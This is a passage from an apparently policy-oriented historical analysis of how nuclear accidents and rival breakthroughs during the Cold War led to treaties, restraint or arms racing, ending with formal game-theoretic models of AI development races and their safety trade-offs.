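The second convention covers help after an accident. The *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) allows any party to ask others for help, wherever the accident began. A state that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it may decline. It must also tell the IAEA, within the limits of its capabilities, which experts and equipment it could make available. The country that asks for help directs the work on its own territory, repays the costs unless the helper waives them, and protects foreign staff from arrest and lawsuits, though states may opt out of much of that legal protection. The convention does not oblige a government to ask for help, so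 another leadership could refuse foreign experts as freely as Moscow could have in 1986.

### The operators' association and the 1994 convention

In May 1989, companies that ran nuclear power stations on both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. WANO sends engineers from other companies to examine a member's plant and report back in confidence. Members also share records of faults, so that other plants can correct the same problem before it causes an accident. The scheme places no obligations on governments, and an operator that ignores the engineers' advice faces pressure from other operators rather than legal action. But WANO covers how people run reactors, which the two 1986 conventions do not.

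Governments did not agree on binding rules for reactor safety itself until 1994. Experts met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994 to draft the Convention on Nuclear Safety, according to the IAEA's record of the conference that adopted it. The convention came into force in October 1996. The Soviet Union no longer existed by then, so the convention is weaker evidence of how rivals behave after an accident than the 1986 agreements are.

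The *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* (Centre for International Law, 1994) applies only to civil power stations on land. It requires each party to license and inspect its plants and to keep its regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. Each party must also assess a plant's safety before construction and throughout its life, prepare emergency plans, and consult neighbouring countries that a proposed plant is likely to affect. Every party reports on its progress at meetings no more than three years apart, where the others may question it.

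The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which its drafters called an "incentive Convention", commits states to general principles instead of detailed technical standards. Most of its duties require "appropriate steps", which each government interprets for itself. The provision closest to restraint requires states to review old reactors and make all reasonably practicable improvements. If a state cannot bring a plant up to standard, it "should" carry out plans to close it as soon as practically possible. When choosing the date, it may consider its energy supply and the social and economic effects of closure. Ukraine kept one of Chernobyl's undamaged reactors running until December 2000, and Russia was still operating several RBMKs in 2025.

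### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Very little radiation escaped, but officials gave conflicting advice and about 140,000 people left the area.

The reforms that followed the 1979 Three Mile Island accident were mostly American. A presidential commission under John Kemeny criticised the industry and its regulator, which then tightened its rules on training, control-room design and emergency planning. By the end of the year, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, a model later copied by the founders of the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Other governments sent observers and revised their own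 rules. The IAEA began offering safety reviews on request, but nobody negotiated a treaty. The accident had exposed failings that Americans could correct at home, and had given other countries no grievance against the United States.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima plant on Japan's Pacific coast, and a tsunami flooded its back-up generators. Three reactors melted down over the following days. The accident has the same rating as Chernobyl on the IAEA's seven-level scale, introduced in 1990, but the wind carried most of the fallout out to sea. IAEA members endorsed an action plan in September, about as quickly as they had adopted the conventions of 1986. The plan encouraged states to test their plants against extreme natural disasters and to invite foreign reviewers, but did not require them to do either.

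Some governments wanted stricter rules. Switzerland proposed amending the 1994 convention to require states to design new plants to prevent lasting contamination outside the site, and to upgrade existing plants towards the same goal. The United States and other countries opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 the parties instead adopted its main ideas in a non-binding declaration.

### Which features made the difference

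| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Fukushima, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Harm across borders | Almost none | Contaminated land and food in many countries | Slight |
| Source of the radiation | Clear | Clear after Sweden's detection | Clear |
| International agency | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA |
| Drafts to hand | None for a treaty | Voluntary guidelines on reporting and assistance | A Swiss amendment, from 2013 |
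| Government's conduct | Open but confused | Secretive, then partly open | Slow, but without denying the accident |
| International response | Voluntary reviews and guidelines | Two binding conventions | A non-binding action plan |

Of the three accidents, only Chernobyl led to treaties. Clear attribution and an existing agency were present in all three cases, so they were not sufficient causes, though either may have been necessary. The severity rating does not explain the difference either, since Fukushima had the same rating as Chernobyl.

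Harm across borders matches the outcomes best. Farmers in Britain and Scandinavia lost income because of a Soviet reactor, and their governments could do nothing about that reactor on their own. But Chernobyl was also unusual because the Soviet government at first kept silent, which gave the neighbours a specific complaint that a treaty could address, and because the IAEA had already worked out most of what such a treaty should contain. Gorbachev's willingness to open up probably mattered as well, since a Soviet leadership that refused to discuss the accident could have blocked or boycotted the negotiations. Because these features occurred together, it is impossible to tell from the three accidents how much each contributed.

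In 2015 governments declined to bind themselves to the Swiss amendment, even though they had an agency, a draft and an accident whose source nobody disputed. One reason may be that few countries outside Japan had suffered. Another may be that the easier agreements already existed. The 1986 conventions asked governments to communicate in an emergency, whereas the Swiss amendment would have imposed obligations that could make their reactors more expensive or force them to close some. I expect the same resistance after another Chernobyl, because such rules would cost just as much.

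A comparison of past warning shots, written for people who work on AI policy, also covers cases outside nuclear power. It concludes that a shock is more likely to produce an international agreement when a capable institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests align, and a workable solution is ready.

Protecting the ozone layer is the most successful case of restraint in response to a shared danger. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers resisted controls for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which, unlike the Chernobyl conventions, capped production. The United Nations Environment Programme had already prepared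 the negotiations, and DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had come to support limits because it expected to sell substitutes. A shared danger can therefore lead to restraint when giving up the technology costs little.

COVID-19 met some of the conditions and did far more harm than Chernobyl, but the results were weaker. The World Health Organization already existed and the disease reached almost every country, but governments disputed its origin and rich countries bought up vaccines for their own people. Negotiators needed more than three years to reach the pandemic agreement of 2025, which has no means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

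The five conditions are a useful checklist but weak evidence about causes. The authors drew them from the same few cases they compare, and chose those cases partly because people often mention them in debates about AI. The conditions also overlap, as the authors acknowledge. DuPont's substitutes, for example, were both a ready solution and the reason interests aligned. Aligned interests are also hard to recognise before an agreement exists, which makes the list less useful for prediction.

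### Reactor building after the accidents

None of the agreements capped the number of reactors, so any restraint had to come from individual countries. The Soviet Union at first showed little. It had planned to build 35 reactors between 1986 and 1990, and in an analysis that Savranskaya summarises, the CIA estimated that the accident had removed only four or five from the programme. Most of the planned reactors were of a newer type, and Moscow wanted to depend less on oil and gas. The CIA also wrongly expected public opposition to have little effect. By 1990 protests had stopped work at several sites, and Ukraine's parliament had placed a moratorium on new reactors, which it lifted in 1993.

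Elsewhere the response varied. Italy voted against nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and closed its last reactors in 1990, while France kept building new ones. Fukushima led to at least as much restraint, although the international response was weaker. Germany shut eight reactors within months and the last three in 2023. Japan, which had 54 reactors before the accident, ran none between September 2013 and August 2015. China stopped approving new plants but resumed in 2012. An accident can therefore lead to either substantial restraint or a treaty without the other. None of these countries was giving up a lead over a military rival, which probably made stopping easier.

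### Chernobyl and nuclear arms control

Some argue that Chernobyl even helped to end the nuclear arms race by changing Gorbachev's mind. If so, an accident with a civilian technology led to restraint in weapons, where the pressure to race is strongest.

Zubok argues in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning* that Gorbachev had been hesitating between traditional Soviet nuclear policy and his own wish to abolish nuclear weapons, and that Chernobyl "forced his hand". The clean-up reminded senior officials of the Second World War, but this time they took it as a lesson against secrecy and military build-up. Eduard Shevardnadze, then foreign minister, later said the accident "tore the blindfold from our eyes". Gorbachev told Richard Nixon, the former American president, that a weaker country could destroy its enemy by exploding its bombs on its own soil, so a lead in weapons was worthless.

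Soviet policy also changed in the following months. At talks in Stockholm that ended in September 1986, Moscow accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time. At his October summit with President Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik, Gorbachev offered to halve the Soviet Union's intercontinental missiles and to leave British and French weapons out of the count. The summit collapsed because Reagan would not give up plans to test parts of a missile defence in space, but in December 1987 the two leaders signed a treaty abolishing their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. Its inspections built on the Stockholm precedent.

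The Politburo record is weaker evidence than it first appears that Chernobyl changed Gorbachev's view of nuclear weapons. In the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session, June 5, 1986* (1986), he says that one or two more such accidents would be "worse than from a total nuclear war", a remark people often quote as a sign of that change. But he was not discussing missiles. In the notes, the remark follows a demand for discipline, in which he told officials that nobody responsible should count on mercy. The comparison does show how seriously he took the accident.

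The main objection to crediting Chernobyl with Gorbachev's disarmament policy is that the policy began earlier. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons on 6 August 1985, more than eight months before the explosion, and had extended the halt once by February 1986, as the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986) reported. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Zubok himself traces the policy largely to domestic reform, which Gorbachev could not pay for while matching American forces. In a 2006 essay, Gorbachev cited the January proposal to reject the idea that the cost of the clean-up had ended the arms race, but he also wrote that Chernobyl had opened his eyes "like nothing else".

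These accounts are consistent if Chernobyl strengthened a policy that Gorbachev already had. It gave him a vivid argument against generals who insisted on parity, and it discredited the secrecy that had kept foreign inspectors out. The accident's most likely real effect was Soviet acceptance of inspections, which came after it and reversed a long-standing position. But the Stockholm talks had been under way since 1984, and a leader with Gorbachev's aims might have made the same concession anyway. Chernobyl seems unlikely to have led to arms control under a leader who wanted more missiles.

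The accident had no similar effect in Washington. Jack Matlock of the National Security Council staff called the Soviet handling of it a "PR fiasco" and saw ways to "capitalize on this indirectly", but warned against pushing Gorbachev into a corner. When Gorbachev extended the test moratorium in May, he presented Chernobyl as an "ominous warning" of what nuclear war would bring, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet extends test ban. Cites Chernobyl as ominous warning*. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986) reported that he extended it again in August, until the end of the year, and that the State Department repeated that a moratorium was not in American interests. FBIS (1986), the American government's foreign media monitoring service, noticed signs of unease in Moscow, including a party official's remark that the halt was a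 "risky step" while the other side kept testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

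## Historical cases that do not fit the pattern

The Soviet bomb, Sputnik and Chernobyl fit the simple hypothesis at least roughly, but other cases from the same decades fit it badly. China's first atomic test in 1964 and India's in 1974 each helped bring Washington and Moscow into a shared agreement. Several nuclear accidents in the 1950s and 1960s did serious harm but led to no prompt restraint between rivals. The table sorts the cases by the kind of shock and by what the leading nuclear powers did in the next few years.

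| | Racing, or no prompt restraint | Restraint or safety cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival revelation** | Soviet bomb (1949), Sputnik (1957) | Chinese test (1964), Indian test (1974) |
| **Accident** | Castle Bravo fallout (1954), Kyshtym explosion and Windscale fire (1957), bomber crashes at Palomares (1966) and Thule (1968) | Chernobyl (1986) |

Some of these placings are debatable, because governments often did something from both columns.

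### China's test and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected the test but disagreed about its consequences. According to the National Security Archive, analysts at the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious, while one Pentagon office projected 100 million American deaths if the two countries fought in 1980. President Lyndon Johnson's advisers also discussed destroying the Chinese programme before it could produce a bomb. A record of their 15 September meeting, published by the Archive, shows that they provisionally ruled out a strike.

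After the test Johnson asked a committee to review policy on the spread of nuclear weapons. It was chaired by Roswell Gilpatric, the former official who had revealed the American lead in missiles in 1961. Some in the government thought China's neighbours might need their own bombs. In November Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, said he could imagine situations in which Japanese or Indian weapons would be desirable. The committee unanimously disagreed. It warned in its *Report by the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation* (Office of the Historian) that an Indian or Japanese bomb would probably lead Pakistan, Israel and Egypt to want one, and that Germany and other European countries might then follow.

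The committee worried more about other countries following China's example than about China's arsenal. China had shown that a country could build a bomb "even with modest industrial resources", and its success had strengthened the belief that a leading power needs one. The United States already had about 29,000 warheads, and a few thousand more would not have made the bomb less attractive to India.

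The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It recognises only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers, and forbids them to give bombs to anyone else. The other members promise not to acquire bombs and to let the IAEA check their civil nuclear material. The treaty requires only negotiations "in good faith" on existing arsenals. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and did not join until March 1992, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026).

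Gilpatric's committee thought other countries were unlikely to go without the bomb indefinitely if the two superpowers kept racing, and it proposed measures that would have bound the superpowers as well as other countries.

| Proposal in the 1965 report | Whom it would mainly limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons | Countries without them | Signed in 1968 |
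| Nuclear-free zone in Latin America | Countries without them | Signed in 1967 |
| Ban on all nuclear tests | Everyone | Signed in 1996, still not in force |
| End to making bomb material | United States and Soviet Union | No treaty |
| Freeze on missiles and bombers, with cuts of perhaps 30 per cent | United States and Soviet Union | Partial freeze in 1972, deep cuts agreed in 1991 |
| Halt of 18 to 24 months in building new launchers for long-range and defensive missiles | United States and Soviet Union | Not adopted |

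The superpowers responded to China's test with some racing as well as restraint. They quickly agreed on limits for countries without the bomb but took much longer to agree on limits for themselves. By independent estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 5,000 warheads in 1964 to more than 9,000 in 1968. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and then fell, largely because the armed forces were retiring old weapons. In September 1967, Defence Secretary McNamara announced a missile defence system and justified it by the threat from China.

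Scholars disagree about how much the test contributed to the treaty. The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Blasts from the Past* that the committee's recommendations helped transform American policy and prepared the way for the treaty. But their influence was not immediate. According to a memorandum in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Johnson's national security adviser told him that Rusk had "real doubts" about the report and that there would be no public discussion of it for the time being. The White House never issued the order to put the recommendations into effect.

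The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives China's nuclear test more weight in his book *Stopping the Bomb*. He argues that U.S. officials had believed they could let a few friendly countries have the bomb without others following, and that the test convinced them they couldn't. In a published exchange with Miller about the book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Andrew Coe replies that the change began under President John F. Kennedy in 1961, when the United States created an arms control agency and backed a United Nations resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons. Coe also suggests that the test had a simpler effect, exposing a flaw in a policy that had assumed only industrial countries could build a bomb.

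Coe's own explanation, developed with Jane Vaynman, helps explain why the two rivals could agree. If Washington had armed its allies with nuclear weapons, Moscow would have done the same, and each would have lost influence over its allies without gaining much on the other. The spread of the bomb endangered both superpowers, and neither could stop it alone. For relations between Washington and Moscow, China's test was therefore more like an accident than like the Soviet test of 1949. This partly supports the simple hypothesis but also complicates it, because the same event can be a relative loss for one pair of states and a common danger for another.

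China's weakness made the agreement easier, since neither superpower had to give up anything to keep its lead. But weakness alone wasn't enough, because Britain in 1952 and France in 1960 were also weak newcomers, and the United States responded to the British bomb by sharing its weapon designs with Britain, starting in 1958. Jayita Sarkar, another reviewer, asks why the Chinese and Indian tests caused so much more alarm than the British and French ones, and whether a divide between rich and poor countries was part of the reason.

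### India's test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device underground and called it a peaceful experiment. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had sold to India, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which such reactors need. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) reports that in June Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy". He then approved talks with other countries that exported nuclear technology.

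On 25 March 1974, eight weeks before India's nuclear test, American officials proposed talks among nuclear exporters. The Non-Proliferation Treaty covered exports of nuclear materials and equipment, but did not clearly cover the knowledge needed to enrich uranium or extract plutonium, and an existing committee of exporters did not include France. India's test made a known problem urgent after officials had already proposed a solution, much as Kingdon's theory of policy windows would predict.

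Kissinger chose a small, discreet meeting over a large public conference. The first members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty and feared that poorer countries would see the group as a "cartel". It joined after Kissinger promised that the group would act only by consensus, which kept the rules close to what the most reluctant member would accept. The voluntary 1975 guidelines called for "restraint" in selling sensitive technology and listed items that required IAEA safeguards. Members disagreed about whether to go further and stopped meeting in 1978. They resumed only after the Gulf War revealed how far Iraq's nuclear programme had advanced.

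The suppliers restrained themselves commercially by giving up some freedom to sell. The ADST's *The NPT and the Aftermath of India's Nuclear Test* (2015), a collection of diplomats' recollections, describes how the United States went further in 1978 with a law requiring it to renegotiate its nuclear export agreements. These measures did not limit the suppliers' own weapons, and most of the burden fell on countries that wanted to buy.

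A test by a weak newcomer can lead distant great powers to cooperate and neighbouring countries to race. After China's test, India's prime minister allowed scientists to study a nuclear explosive, although historians disagree about how far China drove the programme that followed. Pakistan began work on a bomb in 1972, sped it up after India's test and tested its own weapons in 1998. In a separate article, Miller argues that such reactions were more common than most scholars think. He argues that only India acquired an arsenal in response to China, largely because the United States worked to stop the others.

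### The fallout from Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, on a coral reef in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), the fallout made islanders gravely ill and forced the evacuation of 236 of them. It also reached the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, which was 14 miles outside the official danger zone. The Americans had hoped to control what the public learned about the test, but the sick fishermen returned to port two weeks later and the story spread around the world.

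The Bravo accident met most of the conditions that favoured a treaty after Chernobyl. Nobody doubted who had caused the harm, it had crossed borders, and a proposal was ready. On 2 April Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. According to the *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* (1956), a US government document, Thomas Murray, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, had suggested to President Eisenhower in February, before Bravo, that large tests be halted. After Nehru's appeal, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked Eisenhower to have the idea examined.

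The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, advised against a test moratorium. They argued that the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could use a moratorium to catch up, then break it. In June the National Security Council rejected one. The *Chronology of U.S. Study of Nuclear Test Moratorium* also records that in October a British diplomat, Harold Caccia, suggested offering Moscow a moratorium "without risk of acceptance and with propaganda advantage". Dulles turned that down, and in 1955 Eisenhower confirmed that he would accept a halt to hydrogen bomb tests only as part of a wider disarmament agreement. The one early result was a scientific committee on radiation, which the United Nations set up in December 1955 and both superpowers joined.

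The Joint Chiefs' advice fits Tan's point about incentives, since the fallout harmed everyone but a pause threatened the American lead.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union finally stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, classes this moratorium as a partial success that later failed. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and countries tested more nuclear weapons in 1962 than in any other year. In August 1963, more than nine years after the Bravo test, the three powers signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

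The Castle Bravo accident helped start the movement for a test ban, and so contributed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. But the treaty's main effect was to stop the fallout. The arms race continued because the treaty allowed underground testing, and about two-thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after it. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain removed a harm they shared on terms their weapons designers could accept, much as governments later did with the conventions adopted after Chernobyl.

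### Three shocks in a fortnight

In autumn 1957, two serious nuclear accidents happened within two weeks, one before Sputnik's launch and one after. The same leaders were in office during the same Cold War, so these events come closer to a controlled comparison than cases decades apart.

The first accident happened on 29 September at a secret plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals. The cooling system failed in a tank of liquid radioactive waste, the contents dried out and overheated, and the tank exploded. A local newspaper attributed the glow in the sky to the northern lights. A radioactive plume spread for about 300 kilometres, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people from their homes over the next two years.

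The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. On 10 October, workers at Windscale in north-west England found that one of the two reactors making plutonium for British bombs was on fire. They put it out with water over the next two days. Radioactive iodine drifted over England and reached mainland Europe, and officials destroyed milk from farms across about 200 square miles.

Sputnik set off the American reaction described earlier, while the accidents produced no agreement between states. The IAEA opened its first general conference in Vienna on 1 October, two days after the Kyshtym explosion, so the lack of an institution can't explain the difference.

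The obvious explanation is that hardly anyone outside the Soviet Union knew about Kyshtym. The Soviet government could not describe the explosion without admitting that the plant existed and giving clues about how much plutonium it made. By about 1960 the CIA had reports of an accident in the area but kept them secret, perhaps to protect its sources or to avoid alarming Americans about their own plants. When Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976, the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story. The Soviet government confirmed the accident in 1989.

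The Windscale fire was public knowledge, but Britain played it down. Congress had restricted the sharing of nuclear secrets even with allies since 1946, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted those restrictions lifted. Sputnik gave him his chance, and when he met Eisenhower in Washington on 23–25 October, Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. Within days Macmillan received a frank report on the fire by the physicist William Penney, and he wrote in his diary that publishing it might put Congress's agreement at risk. The government released a milder account in November, which blamed errors of judgment by the operators, and kept Penney's full report secret until 1988. In July 1958 the United States and Britain signed an agreement to cooperate on nuclear weapons.

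The race had also made the Windscale fire more likely. Britain was rushing to test a hydrogen bomb before a moratorium could stop it, and engineers had altered the reactor's fuel cartridges to make more bomb material, which reduced the safety margin. Four weeks after the fire, on 8 November, Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb. It showed some restraint at home by never restarting the two Windscale reactors and by creating an inspectorate for civil nuclear plants, but it kept making plutonium in newer reactors.

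Sputnik and the Kyshtym accident, both in autumn 1957, are an imperfect comparison because Sputnik's makers wanted an audience, whereas the public didn't know of Kyshtym. The accident was therefore not even a potential focusing event, and the comparison can't show how rivals would have responded to a well-publicised accident. It does show that competition can determine which shocks become public. States usually announce breakthroughs that bring them prestige, although Stalin tried to hide his first atomic bomb. They have reason to conceal accidents that might make an ally hesitate or help an enemy.

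The same problem had arisen after Castle Bravo. The National Security Archive notes that, for security reasons, American specialists would not tell Japanese doctors what the radioactive ash contained. Knowing its contents could help the doctors treat their patients, but it could also help a foreign scientist work out how the bomb was built. Any accident with a secret technology creates this conflict, since an honest explanation of what went wrong may reveal a capability.

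### The bomber crashes

By the 1960s the United States kept some bombers armed with hydrogen bombs in the air day and night, so that a surprise attack could not destroy its whole bomber force on the ground. On 17 January 1966 one of these aircraft collided with a refuelling tanker above Palomares, a village on Spain's southern coast. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two of them went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. The US Navy took eleven weeks to recover the bomb that fell into the sea. On 21 January 1968 a burning bomber crashed on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland, and the explosives in its four bombs spread plutonium across the ice. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which officially did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory in peacetime.

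The crashes did lead to one act of unilateral restraint. The air force reduced the flights after Palomares and stopped carrying nuclear weapons on them immediately after Thule. But McNamara had already wanted to end the flights, because missiles in silos and submarines could now survive a surprise attack. The United States gave up a dangerous practice once it had a substitute, as DuPont later did with the gases that damaged the ozone layer.

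In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of its weapons, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might explode and risk starting a war. They also agreed to give notice of missile tests that would go beyond their own territory towards the other country. The agreement covered nuclear weapons themselves, so it counts against the suspicion that rivals cooperate on safety only when it concerns power stations.

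It is harder to attribute the US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents to the crashes. The agreement came more than five years after Palomares and grew out of the strategic arms limitation talks that began in 1969. Soviet negotiators were also worried about China, and in 1970 they privately proposed joint action with the United States against any third country that planned a nuclear attack. The Americans refused. An agreement on accidents was easier to reach, and the crashes had probably made the risk more vivid to both sides.

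Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had to build fewer nuclear weapons. By independent estimates, the Soviet stockpile grew by about 40 per cent between 1968 and 1971. The American stockpile was shrinking, but in 1970 the United States began deploying missiles that each carried several warheads, which soon increased the number of warheads it could fire at the Soviet Union.

### When one event teaches two lessons

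In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba, which showed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to strike much of the United States from close range. Over the next two weeks both governments also saw how easily they could lose control. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow, and another American plane strayed over Siberia. The crisis was therefore a mixed shock, although the shared danger came from a near miss rather than an accident that did great harm.

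The United States and the Soviet Union opened the hotline and signed the partial test ban within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. The 1954 Castle Bravo test had put fallout on the agenda, but years of talks had failed before the crisis gave Kennedy and Khrushchev a stronger reason to reach an agreement. Historians can't determine exactly how much each event contributed.

The Soviet Union also built up its forces after the Cuban missile crisis, going from a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 to about 1,500 a decade later. Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet diplomat, reportedly told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The crisis did not start the buildup, since some of the new missiles were already under development, but it painfully reminded Soviet leaders why they wanted parity. They drew lessons about both the danger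 of war and their own weakness, and acted on both.

The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk led to suspicion and much less cooperation. On 2 April, spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city after workers apparently failed to replace a filter. At least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or producing such weapons but has no inspectors. Admitting the cause would have exposed a programme that broke the treaty, so officials blamed contaminated meat.

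In March 1980 the United States publicly asked for an explanation, and the Soviet Union repeated the story about meat. Some American scientists found it plausible, but others in Washington took the outbreak as evidence that Moscow cheated on arms control, and in the following years the United States spent more on defences against biological attack. The Soviet programme expanded during the 1980s. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson showed in 1994 that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

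Some cooperation followed, but it was slow and weak. In September 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange information about unusual outbreaks of disease and about high-security laboratories. The United States did not restart the offensive programme it had abandoned in 1969, so the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak led to distrust but not to a full race on both sides.

Soviet authorities at first concealed the accidents at both Sverdlovsk and Chernobyl. In 1979, officials could not admit the Sverdlovsk accident without confessing that they had broken a treaty. The Chernobyl reactor was legal and foreigners already knew about it, so Gorbachev could admit that accident and ask for a treaty.

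### What so few cases can establish

The exceptions disprove any claim that revelations always lead to racing or that accidents always lead to restraint, but they can't be used to estimate how much more likely revelations make racing or accidents make restraint. Several cases are in the opening table because they contradict the hypothesis. The table shows restraint or cooperation after two of four revelations and one of six accidents, but because of how the cases were chosen, these proportions are not evidence that revelations are the better route to agreement. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to list all comparable shocks before looking at what followed them.

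The time allowed between a shock and an agreement matters almost as much as the choice of cases. If an agreement must follow within six months, as it did after Chernobyl, neither China's nuclear test nor Castle Bravo counts as a trigger for restraint. Both count if the limit is ten years, but almost any Cold War shock was followed within ten years by some arms agreement, and by some new weapons too.

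The cases also affected one another, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases would. China's nuclear test influenced India's, Sputnik affected how Britain handled the Windscale fire, and the Bravo test and the Cuban missile crisis both contributed to the same treaty.

The documents are more useful for showing what officials thought they would lose. The Joint Chiefs rejected a test moratorium in 1954 because they believed the United States would lose its lead, whereas the 1968 treaty let both superpowers keep theirs. This suggests that how much a country could lose to a rival by holding back if the rival does not explains more than whether the shock was a revelation or an accident.

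## What formal models of technology races predict

When the Joint Chiefs advised against a test moratorium in 1954, they were weighing what the United States would lose if it stopped testing and the Soviet Union did not. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models that represent this loss as a quantity. Each competitor chooses how fast or how carefully to develop a dangerous technology, knowing that its rivals are choosing too. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own.

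In such a model, news of a rival's breakthrough changes a competitor's beliefs about the capability gap between the leader and the follower. An accident changes the competitor's beliefs about the hazard, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. None of the models below includes either of these shocks as an event. They compare races that differ in the gap, the hazard or what the competitors know, so treating a shock as a move from one race to another is an interpretation.

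### A race in which the winner takes all

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

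A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the follower can win only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the follower, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the leader then learns that its lead is only 0.1, it cuts its safety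 to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent.

This is a precise version of the claim that revelations about a rival's progress lead to racing. The technology is no more dangerous than before, but the leader takes more risk because it learns that its rival is closer than it thought, as Americans learned about the Soviet Union in 1949.

Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether teams would be safer knowing less about capabilities. They assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and corner-cutting matters less. For two teams with μ = 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both.

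When each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, the winner takes large risks whenever the two teams are close, even if both are strong. Public knowledge can still lower the overall risk. With μ = 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 42 per cent when capabilities are public.

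The teams in this model would learn nothing from an accident, because they choose the probability of disaster themselves and know it exactly. Luck also plays no part in who wins, since the team with the higher score wins however small its lead.

### When a small lead decides the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, added luck. They kept the choice between safety and performance but gave the weaker side some chance of winning. If two states have performance levels k₁ and k₂, each equal to capability minus safety, the first wins with probability

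exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

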